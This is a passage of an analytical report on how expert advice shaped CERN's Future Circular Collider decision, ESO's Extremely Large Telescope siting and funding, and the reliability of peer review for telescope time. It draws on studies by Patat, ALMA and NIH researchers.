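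Delegates met on 6 and 7 November 2025 to examine the report. They concluded that it was a sufficient basis for continuing the studies, and that the funding scenarios and pledges so far justified further work on finding the rest of the money. They also wanted more work on the ring's siting, environmental impact, risk management and cost uncertainty. Problems in these areas could stop the project even if the design is sound, because it also needs building permits and funding.

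The same study includes a cost estimate, which Swissinfo's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe* puts at around 15 billion Swiss francs and heise online at 16 billion euros for the first stage. In November 2025 Nikhef's *CERN member states* (2025) gave a much wider range of 15 to 34 billion euros over several decades, depending on the scenario. The upper figure probably includes the proton collider. A month after the Council had asked for less uncertainty about the cost, the Strategy Group described the cost as "well defined". Both positions can be defended, since the group was comparing the FCC-ee with less developed proposals and the governments were thinking about what they would have to pay.

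### Switzerland's own assessment

Switzerland, which would host part of the ring, arranged its own review in addition to CERN's. In 2024 its state secretary for research, Martina Hirayama, commissioned a national committee, the Comité Suisse pour l'Evaluation du FCC, to evaluate the feasibility study and the project's possible construction. The committee published its findings in January 2026 as *Conclusions of the Comité Suisse pour l'Evaluation du Future Circular Collider*.

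Most of the committee's members came from government. Eight federal bodies took part, including the offices for energy, the environment, public health and finance, as did the canton of Geneva. Experts from the University of Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a national research centre, represented science. The committee advises the Swiss delegation to the CERN Council. Its chair, Ambassador Michael Gerber, also heads that delegation, so he was in effect advising himself. This arrangement works for preparing a national position, but it provides little independent check on the delegate.

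From April to October 2025, small groups each took the chapters that matched their expertise and recorded problems on a standard form, graded by how badly they might affect the project. The committee found no technical showstopper either. Its criticisms were mostly about matters that a panel of physicists would have little reason to notice:

- Swiss law has no clear way to reserve underground space before a project gets approval, so a householder could drill a geothermal probe into the tunnel's safety zone.
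- CERN planned to bring only about 2 per cent of the excavated rock to the surface in Switzerland, far less than the share it would dig under Swiss territory.
- The environmental assessment relied mainly on French and European law and did not yet meet Swiss requirements.
- The socio-economic analysis did not define clearly enough what would happen if CERN simply ran the LHC to the end of its life and built nothing new.

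Gutleber expects the excavation to produce 8.5 million cubic metres of rock, 95 per cent of it a soft sedimentary stone with no established use, and puts the cost of filling quarries with the rock at more than 500 million euros. The Swiss committee asked CERN to consider taking some of the rock back into Switzerland or compensating for it, because the committee wanted to settle the question with France before digging began.

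The committee also did not assess whether the project was financially feasible or compare the FCC with other colliders. It accepted the scientific case in general terms. A Swiss delegate could get a detailed list of conditions for building the FCC from the committee's work, but little help in deciding whether Switzerland should pay for it. France had a comparable body, an interministerial committee that sent CERN its comments on the mid-term review.

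### The choice at Ascona

In May 2025 Fountas told FCC supporters in Vienna that there was no consensus in the Council for going ahead, and "not yet consensus in the community". He said the main issue was affordability. Seven months later the Strategy Group recommended the FCC-ee and reported "overwhelming endorsement" from the particle physics communities of the member and associate member states.

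Other physicists had proposed different machines. Two were linear colliders, which accelerate particles in a straight line to avoid the energy electrons lose when travelling in a circle. Two others would have reused the LHC's tunnel. The group summarised the alternatives as follows.

| Option | What it is | Construction cost compared with the FCC-ee | The group's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
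| Descoped FCC-ee | The same ring with two experiments instead of four, less power and no top-quark run | About 15 per cent less | Narrower and less precise programme |
| CLIC | Linear collider, starting at 380 GeV | About 60 per cent at 550 GeV, the same at 1.5 TeV | Fewer collisions at low energies, so less precision; less mature technology than the LCF's |
| LCF | Linear collider, starting at 250 GeV | About the same at 550 GeV | Fewer collisions at low energies, so less precision |
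| LEP3 | Electron–positron collider in the LHC tunnel | Much less | No top-quark run; not a flagship on its own |
| LHeC | Electrons from a new accelerator against the LHC's protons | Much less | Limited precision; not a flagship on its own |

The best argument for a cheaper machine is that, if governments cannot afford the FCC-ee, a less capable collider within their budget would be worth more. A CLIC that reached 550 GeV would cost about 60 per cent as much as the FCC-ee and would still study the Higgs boson and the top quark competitively, as the group accepted. LEP3 would need no new tunnel. The group replied that none of these machines could match the FCC-ee's breadth, and that none had a viable route to collisions at 10 TeV, where physicists hope to find new particles directly.

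The second reply depends on CERN later building the FCC-hh in the FCC-ee's tunnel to reach 10 TeV. Nobody has approved the FCC-hh, and it needs much better magnets than exist today. To reach that energy, a linear collider would have to rely on plasma wakefield acceleration, which the group called unproven, and stronger magnets are surely the less risky of the two. But a government that doubts it will ever pay for the FCC-hh has less reason to prefer the FCC-ee.

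The Council had also asked for prioritised alternatives, but the group ranked only one, the descoped FCC-ee, which needs the same tunnel and would save a little over two billion francs. It listed the rest alphabetically, arguing that the right substitute depends on why the FCC-ee has failed. That is reasonable, since a shortage of money would point to a different machine from a geological obstacle, but it would leave delegates with no agreed fallback in either case. The Dutch had intended to press for a suitable plan B in case the FCC proved unfeasible, and a smaller version of the same project would not help if the tunnel were the problem.

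Swissinfo reports worries inside and outside the scientific community about the project's environmental impact, and compares its electricity demand with that of a city of 700,000 people. Gutleber puts the demand at 1.3 terawatt-hours a year on average, slightly more than CERN uses now, and suggests running the collider mainly when renewable power is plentiful. Much of that demand would replace existing use, because the LHC would already have closed. He also estimates the carbon footprint of construction at 530,000 tonnes, about as much as three years of CERN's present operation. These are the project's own figures, and the Swiss committee still wanted a more balanced account of the collider's costs and benefits.

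### What the Council adopted in Budapest

The Council met in Budapest on 22 May 2026 and adopted the recommendations as "the scientific vision of the particle physics community in Europe", almost the same words it had used in 2020. The vote was unanimous, according to Canelli (2026), a physicist and a vice-president of the Council. Paris Sphicas, the head of the European Committee for Future Accelerators, welcomed "great support by all the country delegations" (CERN, 2026).

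Governments that had disagreed a year earlier could now vote together because the Council declared in its resolution that adopting the strategy commits no member state to a research policy or to any spending, and that any project at CERN will need separate decisions. A state could therefore endorse the physicists' ranking and still refuse to pay for the machine at the top of it. The unanimous vote is good evidence that governments accept the ranking, but weak evidence that they will build the FCC-ee.

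The Council instructed the management to use the strategy in planning and to seek pledges of money or equipment from member states, other countries and the European Union. It also wants annual reports to help governments make their own decisions. The management must make every effort to enable the Council to decide by 2028, taking account of scientific, technical and financial feasibility. CERN (2026) adds that the results of public consultations in France and Switzerland will also count. An earlier timetable that the Council approved in September 2025 gave June 2028 as the date for possible approval.

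Expert advice therefore settled which collider CERN would like to build, but committees of physicists have no vote on whether it will build one.

### Who would pay

Canelli acknowledges that the FCC would need more money than CERN's current budget can supply. In December 2025 private donors pledged 860 million euros, about 5 per cent of the first stage's estimated cost. The donors included the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the French internet billionaire Xavier Niel. Fountas had told the Vienna meeting that outside contributors might be states or private entities, and that their terms would be linked to the question of who governs the project. The Strategy Group's recommendations do not address the possibility that a large donor might ask for influence over the programme.

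The member states have been cautious in public. The Netherlands named the FCC as its first choice and fully endorsed the Budapest resolution. Germany, the largest contributor to CERN, has in the past doubted whether the project is affordable, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026). That article is a Greek account of a Financial Times interview with Mark Thomson, who became CERN's Director-General in January 2026. It gives neither the date nor the wording of Germany's objection, so it is weak evidence of how Germany would vote in 2028. If the Budapest vote was unanimous, those doubts did not stop Germany from supporting the scientific vision. The Council also made a German, Eckart Lilienthal, vice-chair of the Finance Committee from January 2026, which gives the country a senior role in discussions of money.

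In October 2026 Thomson was visiting European capitals to win support. He argued that the FCC would boost European industry and that scaling it down would discourage young people from going into science. Both are arguments about social merit, in Weinberg's terms, and a Director-General is no more neutral about them than Weisskopf was in 1964. Thomson conceded that as a particle physicist he might be a little biased. His audience also faced ageing populations, higher defence spending and an energy crisis, and the physicists' recommendations give a finance minister no way to weigh a collider against those.

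CERN faced similar resistance over the LHC, which some member states were reluctant to pay for. Canelli recalls that CERN shed roughly 800 permanent staff during construction to absorb the cost, while the United States contributed about half a billion dollars. The United States had cancelled its own larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli attributes the different outcomes to political will. A strong scientific case did not stop Congress from cancelling the American collider, but her comparison does not establish what would secure the FCC, for which CERN has to persuade 25 governments.

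Deadlock in the Council would also work against the project, because the existing plan would stand. In 2000 a divided Council let LEP's closure go ahead because it was already planned. If the Council cannot agree in 2028, the LHC will still run until 2041, but CERN will have no approved machine to follow it. The Strategy Group expects the FCC-ee's first beams five to seven years after the LHC stops, so a long delay in agreeing the funding would lengthen a gap that the physicists have already accepted.

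## ESO's Scientific Technical Committee and the Extremely Large Telescope

CERN's member states have until 2028 to decide whether to pay for a machine that physicists have already chosen. ESO's member states faced much the same decision over the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), and they chose to fund it. The telescope, which will have a main mirror 39 metres across, is under construction on Cerro Armazones, a mountain in Chile's Atacama Desert. ESO settled the telescope's site, instruments and funding at different times, so readers can see how much scientific advice counted in each decision.

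### What ESO's convention allows

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden founded ESO in 1962 to give their astronomers a large telescope in the southern hemisphere. The convention, reprinted in ESO's *Basic Texts* (2012), gives the organisation only two organs, the Council and the Director. Each state has one vote on the Council and sends two delegates, at least one of whom must be an astronomer.

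ESO therefore has scientists on its governing body as well as advising it, but those on the governing body represent their governments. UKRI's *European Southern Observatory Council*, a recruitment notice for the British science delegate, lists a record in astronomy and experience of ESO's facilities among its criteria, along with diplomatic skill and a grasp of the national context of Britain's membership.

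The Council may set up any auxiliary bodies it needs and define their mandates. The Scientific Technical Committee is one of these, so ESO's treaty does not protect it as CERN's convention protects the Scientific Policy Committee. The Council could apparently abolish it by an ordinary decision, which takes a simple majority with at least two-thirds of the states present.

The founders listed the first programme in the convention, including a telescope of about three metres, several smaller ones and the buildings to house them. Anything beyond that list is a supplementary programme, which needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states. A state that does not approve it need not pay for it, but a state that does not pay may not take part in the programme or vote on how the others carry it out.

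Member states' contributions are based on national income, using a formula from CERN's convention. No state has to pay more than a third of the total for the first programme, but this cap does not apply to supplementary programmes.

Every observatory since the first has formally been optional, but all the member states take part in all four of ESO's current observatory programmes, according to Llopis (2025) in *ESO High Level Organisational Structure*. The right to stay out still matters because it prevents a majority from making an unwilling government pay for a new telescope. It also gives the large contributors more power than their single votes suggest, because if one of them stays out, the others have to cover its share or build something smaller.

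### A committee with a seat for each country

The Scientific Technical Committee advises both the Council and the Director-General on scientific and technical policy in planning and running ESO, according to ESO's *Scientific and Technical Committee Meeting*. The Observing Programmes Committee, which deals with requests for telescope time, and the Users Committee serve only the Director-General (Geeraert, 2015, *ESO General Overview*). Because the Scientific Technical Committee advises both, it can point out a weakness while the management can still correct it. But its members may then find it awkward to criticise, in front of the Council, a plan they helped improve.

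ESO's *Update from the Scientific Technical Committee* (2013) describes the committee as "composed of representatives from the ESO member states", unlike CERN's *ad personam* members. The committee's composition fits this description. ESO's *STC members 2025* lists members by country, with at least one from each of the sixteen member states. The Netherlands has two, perhaps because one of them, Serena Viti of Leiden, is the chair. Chile, which hosts the telescopes, also has a member. Australia, a partner but not a member state, has a member at large and an observer.

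Members who hold national seats do not necessarily take instructions from their governments. Everyone on the 2025 list works at a university or research institute, and "representative" may mean only that each country's astronomers have someone to speak for them. The arrangement helps small states because they always have an astronomer at home who heard the arguments. CERN's scientific delegates serve a similar purpose.

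Allocating seats by country also has a drawback, because institutes in the member states build ESO's instruments. ESO normally pays for the hardware, while groups of institutes supply the staff and receive guaranteed nights on the telescope in return, according to Tim de Zeeuw (2016), then ESO's Director-General. A committee member may therefore have to judge an instrument that colleagues at home hope to build and use. At ESO, unlike in the dispute over LEP, a member's professional and national interests can easily coincide.

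Three sub-committees do much of the detailed work. One covers the telescopes at La Silla and Paranal in Chile. Another covers ALMA, an array of radio antennas that ESO runs with North American and East Asian partners, and APEX, a smaller single-dish telescope nearby. The third, which the Council set up in June 2013, covers the ELT.

ESO times the meetings so that advice arrives before decisions. Its calendar for 2026 has the same order in both halves of the year:

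| Body | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| La Silla Paranal and ELT sub-committees | 16–17 April | 19–20 October |
| Scientific Technical Committee | 20–21 April | 21–22 October |
| Finance Committee | 6–7 May | 3–4 November |
| Council | 9–10 June | 1–2 December |

The delegates have six or seven weeks to read the scientific advice, and the Finance Committee meets during that time. The delegates also meet less formally as the Committee of Council in March and October, shortly before the scientists meet. They can therefore discuss a question before they receive the Scientific Technical Committee's advice on it, but they formally vote afterwards.

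ESO keeps most of its committees' papers behind passwords, but it did release the recommendations from the Scientific Technical Committee's October 2013 meeting. They went well beyond astronomy, covering the budget up to 2017 and a reorganisation of ESO's staff. When the Council began revising ESO's long-term strategy in 2019, the committee's chair sat *ex officio* on the working group with five Council delegates.

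The committee can answer some questions almost alone, such as whether to continue work on an instrument called PRIMA. PRIMA was meant to combine light from the telescopes at Paranal and measure the positions of stars extremely precisely. The committee was already particularly concerned about it at its October 2013 meeting. By 2015 PRIMA was still at least three years from completion, and the European Space Agency had launched Gaia, a satellite that measures star positions, so it was too late for PRIMA to do the planned science. After an external review, the committee endorsed a proposal to stop work on PRIMA and concentrate on newer instruments, and ESO cancelled it.

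### Armazones or La Palma

A separate, temporary body, the Site Selection Advisory Committee, advised ESO on the site of the ELT. Its shortlist had five sites, four in Chile and one on La Palma in the Canary Islands, which belong to Spain, an ESO member state since 2006.

An American-led team was choosing a site for a rival, the Thirty Meter Telescope, and shared its data, so ESO's committee did not restudy the sites that team had already picked out, including Armazones.

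ESO's *E-ELT Site Chosen* (2010) sets out the criteria for choosing the telescope's site. They included the number of clear nights, the amount of water vapour, which absorbs infrared light, and the steadiness of the air, which limits how sharp an image can be. They also included the costs of building and running the telescope and the benefits of having it near other observatories.

The committee found all five sites very good but clearly preferred Armazones, according to ESO's *E-ELT Site Selection Advisory Committee Recommends Cerro Armazones in Chile* (2010). Armazones had the best balance of sky quality and has more than 320 clear nights a year. It is also about 20 kilometres from Paranal, so ESO could run the new telescope together with its existing ones. This advantage is partly a matter of money and convenience, and any site near Paranal would have had it.

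Delegates heard these conclusions on 2 and 3 March 2010, along with offers from both governments. Chile agreed to donate land around the mountain to keep out mining and artificial light. Spain made what the Council later called a "very substantial offer", and the Spanish and Canary Islands governments had said construction on La Palma could begin without delay.

On 26 April the Council approved the Director-General's recommendation to adopt Armazones as the baseline site. In their resolution, the delegates said that scientific quality should be the "overriding driver" of the decision, and that the merits of Armazones outweighed Spain's offer. They also cited the benefits of working alongside ALMA and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope then being planned for the southern hemisphere. Councils rarely put in writing that they have turned down a member state's offer, and why.

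The Canary Islands' astrophysics institute, the IAC, which runs the observatory on La Palma, did not accept the verdict. It raised several objections:

- La Palma's air was better suited to adaptive optics, the use of fast-changing mirrors to cancel the blurring caused by the atmosphere, and this outweighed its slightly smaller number of clear nights.
- The Canaries have no earthquakes to speak of, so the telescope's design could be simpler, and building and running it would cost less.
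- The only public data on Armazones covered barely four years and came from the American-led team, which had itself recommended Hawaii. The IAC had published more than twenty years of data on its own sites.
- ESO should publish the data behind the choice so that other scientists could examine them before the decision became irreversible.

The institute had much to gain from a Spanish site, and had also worked to win a large share of the project for Spanish industry. Its point about Hawaii is weak, since one team's preference for Hawaii over Armazones is not evidence about La Palma. Its points about earthquakes and adaptive optics are serious but hard for outsiders to weigh, because ESO's announcement gave no scores or costs for each site. The request for data was reasonable. ESO promised to release most of its measurements during 2010, but by then the Council had chosen the site. Publishing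 the committee's comparison in March would have taken little effort and let independent astronomers test it.

ESO's convention defines its purpose as building an observatory in the southern hemisphere, and it requires unanimity to choose the state where "the observatory" will stand. The founders were thinking of their first observatory, and the Council evidently did not think these words ruled out La Palma, which is in the northern hemisphere. But if the unanimity rule applied to the ELT, Spain could have blocked Armazones. The resolution does not include a vote count.

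The choice of Armazones is fairly weak evidence that expert advice can withstand national pressure. Only one of the fourteen member states had a site to promote. Chile was not a member, so no government had to accept a site in another member state. The advice also agreed with the Director-General's view and suited ESO's large existing investment at Paranal. A recommendation for La Palma would have been a much harder test, because the Council would have had to set aside both the Director-General's view and the investment at Paranal, and favor one member state.

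### Instruments, votes and phases

Astronomers also largely decided which instruments the telescope would carry. The Scientific Technical Committee endorsed the instrument plan in September 2011. ESO is building three instruments first: MICADO, a camera for very sharp images; HARMONI, which splits the light from each point in a small patch of sky into a spectrum; and METIS, which works in the mid-infrared. The telescope's main scientific aims are to study planets around other stars, the formation of galaxies, the first stars, and the expansion of the universe. De Zeeuw argues that these aims need a telescope of about 40 metres.

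The telescope's size, completeness and pace of construction depended on money. The planned mirror shrank from 42 metres across in April 2010 to 39.3 metres by September 2012, which cut its area by about an eighth.

The Council voted on construction in June 2012. Because the ELT was a supplementary programme, it needed the approval of ten of the fourteen states. It reached ten only because four delegations voted in favour subject to confirmation by their governments. An astronomer on the Council may support a telescope on its merits but cannot commit government money to it. De Zeeuw dates the programme's approval to December 2012, presumably when enough governments had confirmed their votes.

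Spain did not use its right to stay out after losing the site. De Zeeuw reports that all the member states committed significant extra funding, despite the financial crisis of 2008.

Funding was still short. Brazil had signed an agreement to join ESO in December 2010, but its parliament did not approve it until 2015, and the president had not yet signed it at the end of 2016. In December 2014 the Council split construction into two phases and authorised the first, which made up about 90 per cent of the project and was affordable without Brazil.

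Poland's accession made the first phase possible, but this too depended on the other members' goodwill. Under the convention, a new member's payment towards past investment lowers the other states' contributions unless the Council unanimously decides otherwise.

In 2016 prices, the Council limited the cost of completing the first phase to 1,033 million euros, including 93 million for contingencies. It set 110 million for the second phase, which had no funding. The deferred parts were useful ones:

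| Deferred to the second phase | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Laser tomography module | Adaptive optics that HARMONI needs to reach its full potential |
| Five inner rings of mirror segments | 26 per cent more light-collecting area, so shorter observations |
| Spare sector of mirror segments | Easier recoating and maintenance of the main mirror |
| Second pre-focal station | Places for the fourth, fifth and sixth instruments |
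| Supporting systems | Protection from power cuts, better weather data and faster maintenance |

ESO had drawn up a prioritised list of these components by the middle of 2014. The Scientific Technical Committee could comment at an extraordinary meeting that September and a regular one in October, before the Council decided. It is sensible for governments to set a limit and for people who understand the telescope to work out which parts it can best do without. But the limit still affected the science, as ESO went ahead with HARMONI on time but postponed the module that would let it work at its best.

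The contracts for the main mirror gave ESO an option to buy the missing segments, which it could keep open until late 2019. De Zeeuw warned that ordering them later under new contracts would cost significantly more and harm the telescope's early science. He was arguing for more money, so his warning calls for some caution, but restarting a specialised production line is usually expensive. The instrument teams also had a stake, because a bigger mirror would make their guaranteed nights more valuable.

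Brazil's delay also held up an instrument for the Very Large Telescope. In 2013 ESO completed a design study for CUBES, an ultraviolet spectrograph in which Brazilian institutions were to have a strong role. Development was to begin only once Brazil had ratified its membership, though ESO was open to other routes if that failed. A favourable opinion from astronomers could not by itself start the work, because the partners and much of the effort were tied to a treaty that Brazil had not yet ratified.

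In June 2016 the Council allowed ESO to place the remaining contracts for the first phase, even if that meant borrowing from the European Investment Bank. ESO aimed to begin observations in 2024. De Zeeuw argued that moving quickly would cut costs and risk, and improve the chance of finishing before the two American-led rivals. By the end of that year ESO had committed about 80 per cent of the phase's cost, and the Finance Committee had approved the large contracts. ESO was still building the telescope in April 2025.

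## Telescope time at ESO and how reliable peer review is

ESO's governments spent years settling the site and budget of the ELT, but they let astronomers decide what the existing telescopes observe. Astronomers ask for several times more hours than are available, so the Observing Programmes Committee ranks their proposals and recommends to the Director General which should get time. The committee grades hundreds of proposals at once and ESO keeps the grades, so researchers can estimate how often a second group of experts would make the same choice.

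### How the committee ranks proposals

*Peer-review under review* (Patat, 2018) describes the system that ESO used for all proposals until 2022 and still uses for the largest requests. Every six months, ESO divided about 900 proposals among thirteen panels of six astronomers. Each panel covered part of one of four fields, such as cosmology or the evolution of stars. The committee consisted of the panel chairs, three co-chairs and an overall chair.

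Each panel member read every proposal sent to the panel, typically about 70, and graded it at home without seeing the others' grades. The scale ran from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (rejected), and ESO would not schedule anything with a final average above 3. Some referees grade more strictly than others, so ESO rescaled each referee's grades to the same average and spread.

ESO then ranked the requests for each telescope by average grade. Panels normally discussed only the highest-ranked proposals that together made up 70 per cent of the requested hours. A lower-ranked proposal was also discussed if it had sharply divided the referees or if any panel member asked. At the meeting, one member presented each proposal, the others responded, and all of them graded it again by secret vote.

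ESO's software keeps proposals away from reviewers at the applicants' institutes, and panel members have about a week to declare other conflicts. A member with a conflict does not assess the proposal. ESO's *Step by step guidelines for the review* also require applicants to leave out anything that identifies them, and ESO may disqualify a proposal that breaks this rule.

ESO grades proposals without regard to nationality. Australia, a partner of ESO, has no set share of time on the Very Large Telescope (VLT), according to Astronomy Australia's *Australian ESO Publications and Proposal Statistics*. Each December ESO calculates what fraction of the time Australian-led teams won, and Astronomy Australia compares it with the country's share of national income, about 7.5 per cent, so Australia can see what it gets for its money. ESO does balance its review panels by nationality, gender and seniority,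 as Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) explain.

ALMA, the radio array that ESO runs with its partners, has regional quotas for observing time. Europe and North America each get 33.75 per cent, East Asia 22.5 per cent and Chile 10 per cent (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*). Proposals compete mainly within their own region, so reviewers influence which science each region does but not how much time it gets. This largely keeps national bargaining out of scientific judgements, but a good proposal from a region with heavy demand can be rejected while a weaker one from elsewhere gets time.

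### One call a year

ESO has moved from two calls for proposals a year to one. According to ESO, the Director General approved the change after an internal review and discussions with the Scientific Technical Committee and the Users Committee. The first yearly period, number 117, runs from May 2026 to April 2027. The Observing Programmes Committee met in November 2025 to make its recommendations, and ESO's *La Silla Paranal Period 117 Time Allocation* (2026) reports that 13,070 hours were awarded. Proposals for the following year were due by 22 September 2026, and the committee meets only once in 2026, in late November.

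A working group had suggested a yearly call for proposals in 2010, but ESO's software could not handle it. Patat, Leibundgut and colleagues (2024) expected a yearly call to reduce the total number of proposals and give reviewers more time. It would also spare astronomers from submitting the same proposal twice to cover the whole sky, sometimes with contradictory results. Applicants had also had very little time between learning of a rejection and the next deadline.

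ESO has added a Fast Track Channel for work that cannot wait a year. Its first call received 244 proposals requesting about 1,970 hours, with 460 available (ESO, 2026). The oversubscription (hours requested divided by hours available) was 4.3, about the same as in the yearly call, while ALMA's exceeds 7. At these levels reviewers have to turn down many proposals they consider good.

### Would another panel choose the same proposals?

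Patat, who works at ESO, analysed eight years of its proposal grades, up to September 2016. The data covered 14,891 proposals from 3,110 lead applicants, and 142,289 grades that 527 referees gave before their panels met. He used these early grades because the referees had worked independently, and after a discussion it is impossible to know what each would have concluded alone.

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two referees on the same panel agree. Patat took the quarter of proposals that one referee ranked highest and counted how many the other referee also ranked in the top quarter. The average was 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. About 17 per cent of one referee's top quarter fell into the other's bottom quarter. In the middle of the ranking, two referees agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

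Averaging several grades makes rankings more reliable. Patat split each six-member panel into two groups of three and compared their rankings. The two groups agreed on 43 per cent of the top quarter, 46 per cent of the bottom quarter and about 30 per cent of each middle quarter. He also compared the top tenth, because many astronomers believe that any panel would recognise the very best proposals. The groups agreed on only 22 per cent of the top tenth and 30 per cent of the bottom tenth. Chance alone would give 10 per cent.

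To estimate how two full panels would compare, Patat built a model in which every proposal has a true grade, the average that a very large number of referees would give it. Each referee's grade is the true grade plus a random error, converted to that referee's own way of using the scale. The model's one adjustable number, α, is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true grades. The best fit to ESO's data was α = 1.7, meaning that the spread of referees' errors was 1.7 times the spread of the true grades.

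If all referees used the scale in the same way, the average grades of two panels of N members would have an expected correlation of N / (N + α²). That is 0.26 for single referees and 0.67 for panels of six. Patat measured 0.22 between single referees, and his full simulation gave 0.62 for panels of six.

In the simulation, two panels of six agreed on about 55 per cent of the top quarter, so a second ESO panel given the same proposals would have left out nearly half of the first panel's top quarter. A proposal of exactly average merit would be in the same quarter of both rankings only 30 per cent of the time.

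For groups of three reviewers, Patat's model also predicted almost exactly the level of disagreement found at NIPS, a computer science conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted.

Panels remove weak proposals far more reliably than they rank strong ones. In the simulation, about 1 per cent of proposals that truly belonged in the bottom quarter reached the top quarter, compared with 26 per cent of those that belonged in the second quarter and 64 per cent of those that belonged in the top quarter. ESO can grant only about a quarter of the hours requested, so the cut-off falls near the line between the top and second quarters, where a small error in a proposal's average grade can decide whether it gets time.

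Patat acknowledged that the idea of a true grade is debatable. The idea makes the average opinion of referees correct by definition, so a prejudice that most astronomers share would count as truth. The study measures how consistent reviewers are but cannot show whether they choose the best science.

### Do reviewers pick the right projects?

Much of the evidence on that question comes from medicine, mainly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most publicly supported medical research in the United States. The NIH can follow grants for years and count the resulting papers, citations and patents.

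Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different ones. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given list of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, sixteen at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the study is strong evidence that reviewers cannot tell good applications from excellent ones but almost no evidence about whether they can spot poor ones.

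Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants later produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents building on the work. The link remained after they allowed for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution, so the reviewers were doing more than rewarding reputation.

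Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then reanalysed the grants in those data that had scored in the best fifth, a little over 100,000 of them, and found that the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible because scores can be informative across a wide range of quality but much less so among the applications that a heavily oversubscribed funder is choosing between. Neither analysis could follow the rejected applications, so reviewers may be better at excluding bad work than these results suggest.

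Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the idea that more distant reviewers are fairer. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tested this with almost 100,000 NIH applications. Among reviewers who had cited an applicant's earlier work, she compared permanent committee members with temporary ones, who know the field equally well but have less influence. Applicants did better when the reviewers who knew their work were permanent members, which is a sign of bias. But those reviewers were also better at judging which projects in their field would succeed. Li estimated that removing the influence of such ties would lower the quality of the research funded, measured by later papers and citations, by 2 to 3 per cent. This suggests that a committee of complete outsiders would choose slightly worse projects.

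Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at a medical school, published as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 reviewers, who scored fifteen each. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, those that combined medical subject terms in ways not seen before in the literature. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which seems to contradict Li. But Li measured ties to an applicant's earlier work, while Boudreau and colleagues measured how close the subject was to the reviewer's own. An expert may see more flaws in a familiar topic and still favour people whose work they respect.

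The penalty for novelty gives some support to the worry, which Polanyi accepted, that scientific opinion can hold back original work. But unusual projects may also fail more often, which would justify some caution. The scores alone don't show whether the penalty reflects prejudice or good judgement about risk.

### Applicants as reviewers

A more immediate problem for ESO's panels was that their members had too much to read. In 2009 Merrifield and Saari proposed that applicants review each other's proposals, a system known as distributed peer review. Each applicant agrees to assess a fixed number of other proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals, and nobody has to travel to a meeting.

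ESO tested distributed peer review on proposals submitted in 2018. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*. They recruited 172 volunteers and assigned eight reviewers to each proposal. ESO's ordinary panels graded the same proposals, and the trial had no effect on who got time. Random groups of three volunteers agreed on about 40 per cent of the proposals in the top quarter and 30 per cent of those in the middle quarters, which matched the level of agreement within the panels before their meetings. The team concluded that the two methods were equally subjective.

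The trial also compared two ways of choosing reviewers. One imitated ESO's usual practice, and the other used software to estimate reviewers' expertise from their publications. The software contradicted reviewers' own view of whether they were expert or ignorant in only about 10 per cent of cases. The trial's main drawbacks were that reviewers could not question each other and that more people saw confidential ideas.

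ESO adopted distributed peer review in 2022 for requests of up to 16 hours. Each applicant grades ten proposals, and ESO rejects the proposal of anyone who fails to do so. *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023) reports that all reviewers submitted their reviews on time in the first two rounds. Applicants also found the comments more useful than those from panels, especially when their proposals had failed. The Scientific Technical Committee recommended keeping the arrangement unchanged for two more rounds to gather evidence.

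Applicants who judge their rivals have a reason to mark them down. ESO bars reviewers from grading proposals from their own team or institute, but it cannot exclude competitors, because all the reviewers are competitors. Cheating would gain them little, however, because in the first round each reviewer could affect only ten of the 435 proposals and supplied one grade in ten for each. The greater danger is probably carelessness, since reviewers don't have to defend their grades in a meeting.

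The method has expanded quickly. ESO reports that applicants reviewed 50.2 per cent of proposals in Period 116, the last under the old calendar, and 70 per cent in Period 117. These proposals accounted for 15.8 per cent of the hours requested in Period 116 and 24 per cent in Period 117. Panels reviewed the rest. ESO set different limits for different fields to even out the panels' workload, and applicants did not know when they applied whether a panel or other applicants would review their proposals.

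ALMA has gone further. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, and in 2021 it began to have about 1,000 applicants a year review proposals instead. Since 2022 applicants have reviewed everything except Large Programs, which make up about 2 per cent of proposals. Carpenter and Corvillón compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals. Applicants ranked ten proposals each, and for 26 per cent of the proposals one reviewer gave the best possible rank and another the worst. The old panels had disagreed about as much. When Carpenter and Corvillón converted the panels' early scores into rankings of ten, the typical spread was 2.59 places, compared with 2.63 for applicants.

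Panel discussion reduced disagreement modestly. The spread fell to 2.40 places after the panels met. Before meeting, two panel members put a given pair of proposals in the same order about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Afterwards they did so 63 to 71 per cent of the time. But members who listen to each other tend to converge whether or not they are right, so this does not show that a second panel would have reached the same view.

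Applicants also wrote about 16,000 reviews a year. ALMA asked reviewers to rate a sample of each other's comments without seeing the scores. They rated 54 per cent as high quality and 10 per cent as poor. Students' reviews were rated about as highly as senior astronomers'. The reviewers who responded were more diligent than average, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### Names, nations and language models

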